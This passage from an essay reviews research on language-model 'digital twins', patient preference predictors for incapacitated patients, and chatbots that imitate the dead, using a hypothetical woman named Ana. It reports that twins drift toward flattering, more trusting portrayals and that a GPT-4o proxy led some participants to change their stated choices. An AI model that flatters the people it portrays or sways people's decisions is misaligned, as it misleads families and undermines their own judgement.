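Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the twins' mistakes. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.252 away from those of its own human, but only 0.175 away from those of a model with no personal data. Some of the distance from the humans is unavoidable, because people are inconsistent and no model can predict their slips, but that doesn't explain why twins given such different records answered so similarly.

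Where the twins differed from the generic model, they leaned towards stereotypes. The average distance between a full twin and a model of the same person given only demographic facts was just 0.132. Suppose Ana's proxy supports higher pay for nurses. Her messages may justify that answer, but the model may have given it only because she is a retired nurse.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. The team calls this distortion representation bias. People with strong or unusual convictions therefore tend to get worse proxies, although those convictions may be what their families most want preserved.

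The twins were also ideologically biased. They were more likely than the people they modeled to think that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. A proxy with these leanings could make Ana seem slightly kinder and more relaxed about technology than she was. Her family might not notice, especially since most of the changes are flattering.

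The team calls the last distortion hyper-rationality, meaning that the twins' answers were too well informed and too rational. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, such as those about the fees that companies add to prices. They also lacked some well-known human biases. In one new experiment, they did not share people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed that tendency strongly in a classic experiment, probably because the base model's training data described it. A builder who tests a proxy only with famous questionnaires may therefore overrate it.

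### Why the two groups disagree

Peng and colleagues conclude that digital twins are not ready for use, while Park and colleagues conclude that interviews and surveys make simulations of people considerably better. Both conclusions can be right because the two studies measured different things.

The two teams calculated correlations differently, for one thing. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team originally calculated a correlation across all of one participant's answers. That figure can be high even if the model has no information about the person. Like most people, Ana agrees strongly that children deserve kindness and disagrees strongly that bribery is fine, so a generic model would get the pattern of her answers largely right. Peng's team calculated a correlation across participants for each question. This removes whatever everyone has in common, so it is a better test of whether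 the model has learned anything about the individual.

The tests also differed in how close the questions were to the record. Park's team checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, participants had stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews and had given grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The models with survey data had also received the participants' other answers to the same questionnaire. By contrast, Peng's twins had to answer questions about online advertising using results from personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

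A German study suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. They compared people on one question at a time, as Peng's team did, and their best correlation was 0.590, about three times as high as that team's. The two studies used different models and participants, so the closeness of the questions may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a large part.

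How much a person's record appears to help also depends on the baseline. Peng's demographic model was given 14 facts about each person, including their political party, ideology and religious attendance, while the demographic model in one of Park's comparisons was given only five. The more facts the baseline includes, the less a record can add. The headline figure of 86% of a person's own consistency is also less impressive beside the 74% reached with demographics alone.

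In the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues tested their own models for the distortions that Peng's team had reported. The answers of the model based on interviews and surveys matched the person's 73% of the time and a generic model's 64% of the time. For the demographic model, the figures were 61% and 75%. Seven of eight statistical distortions were roughly half as large in the interview-and-survey model as in the demographic model, but hyper-rationality did not improve. Three members of the team have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, so they have a financial interest in the results. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

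Taken together, these studies suggest that a record helps a lot with questions close to its contents and very little with distant ones. A single score conceals this. Suppose Ana's builder sorts her 200 questions by how much the record contains about each:

| Ana's answer in the record | Questions | Ana repeats | Proxy matches | Basic model matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 40 | 36 | 35 | 25 |
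| Possible to infer | 70 | 56 | 50 | 46 |
| Absent | 90 | 68 | 53 | 57 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 138 | 128 |

The totals are the same as before, but the proxy's advantage comes entirely from the 110 questions where the record contains something useful. On the other 90, the proxy does slightly worse than the basic model, perhaps because it reads too much into unrelated messages. The family would be better off if the proxy declined to answer those questions.

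### What a better record could add

A twin may predict poorly because the person's record contains too little information or because the model uses it badly. To find out which, Peng and colleagues trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same records as the twins plus up to 650 other participants' actual answers to the question being predicted. Even with those extra answers, the model's average correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that a person's answers to 500 standard survey questions contain only limited information about how they will answer a question on a new subject, and that a better language model could not extract much more from them.

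Selecting the right parts of a record can still help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested whether a small OpenAI model could predict which products people from the Twin-2K-500 panel would buy. With the full survey transcript, the model was right 57.3% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Accuracy rose to 62.3% when the model instead received evidence from only seven survey questions, about each person's restraint in spending and taste for unusual brands, plus rules for when each was relevant. People repeated 85% of their own choices, so the model was still far from the best possible result.

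Ye and colleagues found that their organised profiles slightly outperformed full transcripts, and traced most of the gain to a section on what each person values, such as their budget and attitude to risk. In the German study, however, Kinzinger and Hartmann found raw question-and-answer histories more accurate than narrative summaries with all three models they tried. They also found that adding more of a person's answers kept improving the twins, but by less and less. A builder should therefore test a summary against the full record before relying on it.

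So the subjects of Ana's interviews matter more than their total length. If her children are likely to ask her proxy about the house, money and how to bring up teenagers, another hour on those subjects will probably help more than another hundred questions from a personality test.

### Whether twins can replace people's answers

Some researchers hope digital twins can replace some of the people in a survey or experiment. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each of which compared people's answers under two conditions.

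The twins sometimes reproduced the average result well. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the two conditions differed by 0.76 standard deviations among the humans and 0.94 among their twins. But within each condition, the twins' answers were almost no help in predicting which people would answer higher than others. The correlation was 0.003 in this experiment, and the median across all the experiments was 0.028. Randomly reassigning the twins to different people within each condition would not have changed the average result.

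Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins could make up for a study recruiting only 90% of the people it needed. Even an unlimited number of twins can remove at most a share of the variance (a measure of statistical uncertainty) equal to the square of that correlation. Making up for the missing 10% requires a square above 0.1, which means a correlation of about 0.32. The highest correlation in any of the experiments was 0.26. The researchers simulated the shortfall 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, and the twins never made up for it.

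These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, so newer ones might do better. The researchers also tried several models on a different study, about how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them. GPT-5.4 roughly halved the older model's error on the average results, from 44.8 points to 23.3, but the correlation with individuals' answers rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. A model can evidently get much better at predicting a group's average answer without getting much better at predicting any one member's.

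### A test to run before the source is lost

No published test is designed for a family with one source and a few months. The procedure below adapts these studies' methods to Ana's case. It would take her perhaps three or four hours over several weeks.

1. Write about 250 questions before building the proxy. Ana's family should supply many of them, because they know what they will want to ask. Include subjects that her record barely covers, opinions on which she differs from most people her age, and facts she probably doesn't know. Avoid relying on published questionnaires, which the base model may have seen in training.

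2. Have Ana answer alone, before she sees any of the proxy's answers, since these could influence her. Let her choose "I don't know" and "I wouldn't answer that". For about twenty of the questions, ask for her reasons too.

3. Ask her everything again two weeks later. If she is too ill to wait that long, a few days is better than nothing, but she will remember more of her earlier answers and seem more consistent than she is.

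4. Give the builder her answers to 50 of the questions, for adjusting the proxy, and have someone else lock away the other 200. The builder should use the locked answers only once, on the finished version. If they keep adjusting the proxy until it does well on those questions, its score will no longer predict how it does on new ones.

5. Ask someone other than the builder to sort the locked questions into those whose answers are stated in the record, those it gives grounds to infer, and the rest.

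6. Test the proxy with the same base model and instructions that the family will use, and run it several times, because its answers may vary. Put the same questions to the base model alone, and to the base model with a few facts about Ana, including her religion and politics. Her daughter should also guess her mother's answers. If the daughter does better than the proxy, the family should know that before they let it overrule her.

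7. Count matches, mistakes and refusals separately. A proxy that answers 120 questions and gets 96 right makes 24 mistakes, whereas one that answers all 200 and gets 138 right makes 62. Many families would prefer the one that refuses more often.

8. Go through the mistakes with Ana and ask which ones she would mind most. Check whether they lean in one direction, for example by making her more trusting or better informed than she is. Where the proxy gave the right answer, compare its reasons with hers, because an answer with the wrong reasons may not stay right when circumstances change.

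9. Build a trial version using only material from before the pandemic, then ask it about opinions she formed later. This is the closest the builder can get to testing what the proxy will say about events after her death. If it still says that nurses should never strike, the family will have seen how it can miss a change of mind.

10. Let Ana decide which subjects the proxy may speak about, using a rule she agreed to before seeing the results. She might require it to beat the model that knows only a few facts about her by a clear margin, and to offer only dated quotations on every other subject. Store the questions, both sets of her answers and the exact version of the model, so that someone can repeat the test after her death.

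## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Ana answered her test questions in time, but most patients who lose capacity have never taken such a test and can no longer take one. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when someone had to make a key treatment decision. Some patients have signed an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would want or refuse. Many people never write one, and those who do often leave it too vague to settle the decision.

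A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for the patient. In many countries the surrogate should follow the rule of substituted judgment, and make the decision the patient would have made in the present circumstances if able to. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a classic instruction to surrogates to ask what the patient would decide if they "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments". The surrogate should follow any clear instructions the patient left, and should choose whatever is best for the patient if nobody knows anything about the patient's values.

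*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question of fact, about what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that following that decision is right. A computer can help only with the question of fact. But what a patient would decide can conflict with their deeper values. Some people, for example, fear needles so much that they would refuse an intravenous drug they badly need. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, think a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values rather than report that refusal. That seems right, but it makes a predictor harder to test, because someone has to decide which of a patient's answers express those values.

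### How well relatives do

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their systematic review of 16 studies, which covered 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want a treatment in each scenario, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Over 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

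Surrogates' 68% accuracy is better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, so *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in calling them no more reliable than chance. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and couples and families who had discussed the patient's wishes were no more accurate than those who had not. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than relatives. The evidence on discussion is more mixed for scenarios involving dementia or brain disease. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. Across the studies in that review, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

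All these figures measure agreement with what a patient told a researcher, usually while well enough to take part in a study. A healthy person who imagines being on a ventilator may choose differently from someone who has been ill for years. Some patients would also give a different answer a month later, so part of the surrogates' error comes from changes in the patients' own answers, like the 40 that Ana did not repeat. A phrase such as "unlikely to wake" may mean a one in five chance of waking to the patient and one in a thousand to her son.

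The surrogates had an easier job than they would have in a hospital, where they would be frightened and short of sleep and might not understand the medical facts, so Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are right less than 68% of the time in real cases. Real decisions can also do lasting harm to the people who make them. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of relatives who made decisions for someone in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

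### Two kinds of predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a method that used no information about the individual could predict a patient's choice as well as a relative could. They derived a simple rule from opinion surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will not want it otherwise. In the scenarios from the review that gave enough detail to apply the rule, it was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates were right in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

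Relatives do know some useful things. The rule is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, and a daughter may well know that her father is one of them. But she is wrong about other things, and those errors cancel out her advantage.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller version, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as their age, gender, religion, education and experience of illness. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics is to want a given treatment. As Funer and Hempeler explain, Rid and Wendler imagined three ways to use the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, determine the treatment unless a surrogate objects, or determine the treatment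 unless there is a compelling reason to think the estimate contradicts the patient's values.

Many philosophers dislike predicting a patient's choice from what similar people would choose, even if the predictions are good. Suppose that 80% of retired nurses of Ana's age and religion would refuse a ventilator after a massive stroke. That statistic is a reason to expect Ana to refuse, but it wouldn't be her reason for refusing. To meet this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes tuning a language model on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. Patients could also add to this material while well by choosing between hypothetical treatments. The paper calls the result a "digital psychological twin", and doctors and relatives could ask it questions.

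Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no predictor was in clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to ethical concerns. In their view, researchers have been building elaborate copies of advance directives, which state a few general preferences, but an intensive care team treating a severe brain injury needs help with particular decisions under time pressure.

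### The Swiss prototype

The first working predictor trained with machine learning came from Switzerland. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European survey of older people. They predicted only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers divided the participants into five groups and tested each model on each group after training it on the other four.

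The best average accuracy was 70.6%. All three models predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants' partners did, and they matched or exceeded the accuracy usually reported for surrogates.

That is an achievement, but 70.6% has to be compared with a baseline, as Ana's 69% did. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that 65.2% of older adults in the Swiss survey wanted CPR. Answering yes for everybody would therefore score about 65%. The two samples are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the prototype did only about five percentage points better than that simple guess.

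Meier and colleagues also found that only 9.3% of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR outside a hospital, and most of the others were too optimistic. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A model trained on such answers learns to predict what people say when they are misinformed, but substituted judgment presumably requires predicting what the patient would say after a doctor had explained the odds.

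Earp and colleagues describe the prototype as similar to their own proposal, but acknowledge that it uses different methods. The difference is large, because the prototype is not a language model and does not use anyone's emails, and even its personalised version learns from other participants which attitudes go with wanting CPR. It therefore supports the survey-based approach, while the tuned "twin" still has not been tested in a comparable way.

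### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the tuned version could not do its job even if someone built it well. ("P4" is the usual abbreviation for the personalised predictor.) Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A personalised predictor should give the answer the patient would have given, and should base it on values the patient expressed. Without the second condition it is no improvement on the survey-based kind.
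2. Either the patient's digital record contains evidence that bears directly on the decision, or it does not.
3. If it does, doctors and relatives would do better to look at that evidence. The model adds nothing, and tuning discards the date of a remark, the person it was addressed to and whether it was a joke.
4. If it does not, the model answers anyway, using patterns it learned from other people. It may happen to be right, but not because of anything the patient valued, and the family cannot tell this answer from a well-founded one.
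5. The predictor is therefore either unnecessary or unhelpful.

She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. The model correctly predicts that Alice would refuse life support, but what she told her friend is more useful than the prediction. In another version, Alice had said nothing relevant, and the model predicts with equal confidence that she wants to live.

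In the most realistic version, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she has confided doubts to a friend, but she repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgement. A tuned model will probably reproduce the view that appears most often in its training data. Earp and colleagues had suggested training for extra rounds on the more important sources. Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which sources are important can read them directly, and that in this case Alice expressed both views in private conversations during the same period.

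Her third premise slightly overstates the case against tuning. A builder can write the date and the listener's name into every training example, and the model may then learn that Alice talks differently to her friend. But nobody could confirm that it had, because a tuned model's answers cannot be traced to particular messages. For a decision about life support, that is reason enough to prefer using the messages themselves.

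### Showing the patient's own words

Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor types in a question, such as whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and almost no chance of recovery. The software searches her record and returns her statements word for word, each with its date, its context and a link to the original. It sorts them by whether they favor or oppose treatment, and the family and the doctors make the decision.

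Sorting the passages into evidence for and against treatment is riskier than it looks. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence that she might have. Neither inference follows, because plenty of organ donors want every chance of recovery and religious people disagree about ventilators. The labels depend on assumptions about what donors and believers are generally like, so they reintroduce the guesswork that Marchegiani wanted to remove. It would be safer to list the passages by date and let people who knew Alice interpret them.

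Marchegiani accepts that her retriever is worse for privacy than a tuned model. A tuned model might hint at an affair, but a retriever could show the message that proves it, along with whatever the other person wrote. She suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first. The search can also miss evidence. When the evidence it finds conflicts, it doesn't resolve the conflict for the family. She considers this a strength, because a single confident answer would hide a real disagreement in the evidence.

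### Many weak clues

The dilemma is less persuasive when the record contains useful evidence but not the patient's stated view, as will often happen. Suppose Ana never mentioned ventilators or what she would want after a stroke. Her messages do show that she went home early after a hip operation, turned down a stairlift, hated having a neighbour do her shopping and stopped driving before anyone asked her to. Her daughter might read all of them and feel fairly sure what Ana would choose.

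Ten weak clues about what a patient would choose justify much more confidence if they are independent. Suppose each clue about a patient, Ana, is one and a half times as common among people who would refuse long-term ventilation as among people who would accept it. Starting from even odds, one clue raises the probability that she would refuse to 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). Ten independent clues would raise it to 98% (1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1). But Ana's clues are not independent, since they may all reflect one trait, her dislike of being helped. If the ten together are worth only two independent clues, the probability is 69% (2.25 to 1). A person or a model that treats them as independent will be far too confident.

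How Marchegiani's argument applies here depends on what counts as evidence that bears directly on the decision. Her examples include reflections on risk and religious values, so she might count Ana's clues. In that case a model could still be needed, because a retriever can find forty relevant messages but cannot assess how strongly they support a choice when taken together. If the clues do not count, the answer depends partly on what other people are like, since only experience of others suggests that refusing a stairlift is related to refusing a ventilator. But the daughter relies on the same kind of experience. Substituted judgment has always let surrogates reason from a patient's values and past choices, so relying on that experience can't by itself disqualify a model.

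There is some evidence that language models can combine clues about treatment. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 some of each person's choices between treatments and had it predict the rest, which it did correctly about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But these clues were much more closely related to the question than a message about a stairlift would be. The digital twin studies suggest that a record helps far less when the question is less related to its contents, so a prediction about ventilation based on everyday messages may be hardly better than one based on Ana's age and religion.

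Marchegiani's conclusion therefore holds for a tuned model that gives a verdict in the patient's voice. It does not rule out a program that shows the clues, gives a separate estimate of how reliable they are, and reports how often such estimates have been right. Nobody has yet shown that such a program would help a family.

### The defence

Earp and colleagues published their 2026 paper a month before Marchegiani's, so they do not answer her directly, but they address several of the same worries. Two earlier critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had warned that a tuned model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, because builders can choose how strongly the tuning alters the model, and that only a prototype will show how serious it is. This may be true for views the patient expressed, but stronger tuning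 cannot supply a view she never expressed.

On accuracy, they object to comparing a predictor with certainty, because the alternative is usually a distressed relative who is wrong a third of the time, and some patients have no relative. They also cite the simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews, and suppose that a medical version with about 85% accuracy would easily beat most surrogates. But the 85% is normalised accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' 68%, which is not normalised. The simulations' raw accuracy was about 69% in the latest version of that study, on questions that were not about medical treatment.

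They also deny that a predictor has to understand a patient's reasons. Knowing whether Grandpa would want treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows why. A model could also offer reasons for people to check, such as that John emailed Jack in 1990 to say he would never want to live the way Jack's father did after a stroke. This is a good reason if the email exists. But a fine-tuned model could produce the same sentence without any such email, so the example depends on the model retrieving the actual email.

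Several critics would rather spend the money on encouraging people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors and governments have tried this for decades without much success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made end-of-life care match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler still put directives first, both because they are better evidence and because signing one is itself a decision. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a preference someone else infers lacks the moral weight of a deliberate choice.

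One suggestion, which seems to satisfy both sides, is for a predictor to draft a directive while the person still has the capacity to correct and sign it. The only person who can recognise the predictor's mistakes could then fix them, and the signed directive would be their own decision.

### Why nobody can mark the answer

When a doctor acts on a prediction, there is usually no way to find out whether it was right. The patient may have left no view to compare it with. If the hospital withholds treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her afterwards. If she recovers and says, "I'm glad you kept me alive," that is encouraging, but Earp and colleagues point out that it may not match what she would have said before. The illness may have changed her values, and she is looking back on a treatment that worked. Any survey of survivors is also biased, because it leaves out the patients for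 whom treatment failed.

Researchers therefore have to use substitutes. They usually use the method of the 16 studies, in which people with capacity answer hypothetical questions while surrogates and predictors guess their answers. This allows a fair comparison but has all the weaknesses of hypothetical cases. Earp and colleagues suggest adding people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict these patients' choices from older data, then compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This would be closer to the real decision, but it would miss everyone who loses capacity without warning, as Alice did.

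For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) ran four workshops in Singapore in which 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained a model, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to act as their proxy in decisions about CPR. They told it which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives quarrelling about what to do. In each one, the participant chose before seeing the model's recommendation and reasoning, then gave feedback that went into the model's next instructions.

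The headline figure of 86.7% agreement (65 of 75 cases) was measured after participants had read the model's reasoning. The model's recommendation matched the choice they had already made in only 56 cases (75%), and in the other nine of those 65 they changed their minds to agree with it. Even 75% is only slightly better than giving everyone the most popular choice for each scenario, which would have matched 53 of the 75 cases, based on the participants' individual answers. That method would, however, require knowing the popular choices in advance.

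The nine changes of mind may have been improvements. One woman said that the model "give me words that describe what I'm feeling", and others found that it taught them to think about the subject. Another participant complained that it was too agreeable. Whether or not the changes were improvements, a participant's later agreement with the model doesn't prove that it was accurate. If the model can lead people to change their own stated choice, it could presumably sway their relatives too.

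The participants' reasons are at least as useful as the scores. One widow chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to feel that somebody had tried. A model based only on her tolerance for pain would not have predicted that. A man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. He needed a reminder of what she had said, which a signed document or a retrieval system could have given him.

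### Earlier wishes and present ones

Even a correct record of a patient's wishes can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports a systematic review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' end-of-life care preferences stayed the same over time and through changes in health, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A system that presents old values as current ones makes what Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, calls the "frozen self" error. The remedy is to keep asking while the patient has capacity and to date every answer, but once she loses capacity, there may be nothing further to add to the record.

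Dementia raises a harder problem, because a patient may still have wishes after losing the capacity to make decisions. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed her peanut butter sandwiches and painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and asks whether doctors should now let her die of something they could cure.

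Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, in pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, in making one's life as a whole what one thinks it should be. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view about what her life as a whole should be, so Dworkin thought the view she formed earlier should govern. He argued that overriding it would disrespect the person who had the right to decide.

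The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the earlier Margo too much power. Many people do not think of their lives as a story that needs the right ending. Margo also signed without knowing what dementia would be like for her, and she can no longer reconsider. Dresser argued that doctors and the law should give priority to the present patient's interest in continuing a life she seems to enjoy.

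Suppose Ana said in an interview that she would want no antibiotics if she ever stopped recognising her children. She later develops dementia and no longer knows her daughter, but she sings along with the radio and looks forward to lunch. Then she catches pneumonia. Her proxy says, "Let me go, love." This accurately reports what she thought when the builder recorded her, and a better model would give the same answer. The disagreement is about whether that view should still decide her treatment, which no test of accuracy can settle. A proxy that speaks as Ana also makes the contest unfair, because it states her earlier view fluently while she can express what she wants now only through actions such as reaching for her spoon.

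If Ana had never discussed antibiotics and the proxy had inferred her refusal from other remarks, the case for following that refusal would be much weaker. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having made a decision, and an inference from someone's messages is not a decision. Earp and colleagues themselves say that doctors should ask about a patient's present attitudes, which may be clues to her earlier ones or may matter in their own right. When a patient seems content and only a prediction says she would refuse, her doctors should treat the pneumonia.

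### Errors that fall unequally

A wrong prediction poses a greater risk to some patients than to others. Ahmad notes that in the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. This partly reflects different values and partly a long-standing mistrust of hospitals. A model trained on these records may learn that race predicts a wish for resuscitation. Forcing it to recommend these orders equally often for every group would not make it fair, because it would then recommend them for people who do not want them. The builder would have to find out how much of the gap comes from what patients want and how much from what staff asked or recorded.

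One of the two possible mistakes is also worse than the other. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse CPR, the patient dies. If it wrongly predicts that she would accept, her doctors and family can usually reconsider later. Ahmad therefore wants developers to penalise the first error more heavily in training. Suppose a hospital considers the first error nine times as bad as the second, and let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse. Withholding CPR then has an expected harm of 9 × (1 − *p*), and attempting it has an expected harm of *p*, so withholding is better only when *p* is above 0.9, and an estimate of 70% would be far too low. The weight of nine is a moral judgement, though, and patients would choose different numbers. Someone who dreads weeks on a ventilator might consider the two errors almost equally bad.

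A predictor can also be unfair because of what it leaves out. Ahmad points out that families in Confucian traditions usually decide together, and that Islamic ethics stresses consultation. A program that reports one person's preference may be accurate but not answer the question such a family would ask. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were least accurate for people with strong or unusual convictions, so predictors may do poorly for patients whose faith determines what treatment they will accept.

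Most people who have been asked about patient preference predictors support using them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 patients in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if an accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% would not. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else, 14 of them African American. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they decided according to the patient's best interests and didn't need a prediction of the patient's wishes. Some interviewees feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

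The surrogates also tended to think that they should decide whether to consult a predictor and how much weight to give it, regardless of what the patient would have preferred. Patients tend to disagree. While Ana has capacity, she can settle this by stating in her directive whether doctors may consult her proxy and whether her daughter may overrule it.

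## Judging a model of someone who has died

Ana's relatives will go on using her proxy after her death, mostly for questions less serious than whether to treat pneumonia. She can no longer mark its answers, and the test she took while alive covers only the questions someone thought to ask. The relatives will judge the proxy by whether it sounds like her. A faithful proxy would probably pass, but so might one that pleases them by being more patient and forgiving than Ana was.

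### What makes a deadbot convincing

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people chat with two versions of someone they had lost, usually a relative. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person, like a family archivist. Each chat lasted about 20 minutes, and the order varied. Behind the scenes, a member of the University of Colorado team pasted each message into ChatGPT, running GPT-4, then checked the reply, sometimes edited it lightly, and sent it on. The model's only information about the person was what the participant had told the team.

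Participants almost always found the first-person version more believable. One woman said it gave her the closure she had "needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had promised to visit her after dying, thanked the model for keeping the promise.

Tone and wording did the most to convince them. One man's model of his stepfather got the background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. "Once it sounded off, I just couldn't get back into it," he said. A woman noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother never used, but decided to overlook them. Manning and colleagues conclude that people cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct.

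The man with the stepfather shows that survivors can be very good at catching a wrong word, at least in the kind of talk they used to hear. They are less able to judge content. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they had nothing to compare the answers with. Some of the lines that moved them would also suit many other people. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the bot had thought of it. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality description, and most rated it as a good description of themselves. A deadbot that produces warm, general remarks may seem accurate for the same reason.

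The study could not have measured fidelity, because the participants supplied the descriptions and then judged the result. They were comparing each model with the same memories that had gone into it. If a grandson remembers his grandfather as gentler than he was, he will describe a gentle man and then recognise his grandfather in the gentle model that results.

### How survivors shape the likeness

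People who use a deadbot for longer also correct it. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to one for at least a month, two of them for two years. Seventeen told Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, about the person they missed instead of buying a special product.

Users chose carefully what to tell the bots. One woman shared her grandmother's warm memories, illnesses and youthful regrets, but left out anything the family might be ashamed of. Another corrected her simulated father by telling him, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She also admitted to letting his stern and stubborn side slip from her memory, because she did not want him "to become like that". Li and Lan describe the result as an idealised figure based partly on memory and partly on wishes.

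The daughter's correction may make the deadbot more faithful by removing a sentence her father would never have said. But she might also correct a sentence that he would have said and she would rather forget. The software would adjust in the same way, and nothing in the conversation would show which had happened. Suppose Ana was often short with her son on the telephone. Each time he tells the proxy that his mother wasn't like that, it becomes easier to talk to but less like her, and he has more reason to tell his sister that it has become accurate.

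Some users explained mistakes away. One man attributed his simulated uncle's memory lapses to the uncle's age, since "it was normal for him to forget things". Once users reason like this, they can take even an error as a sign of likeness, so their approval no longer shows how closely the model resembles the person.

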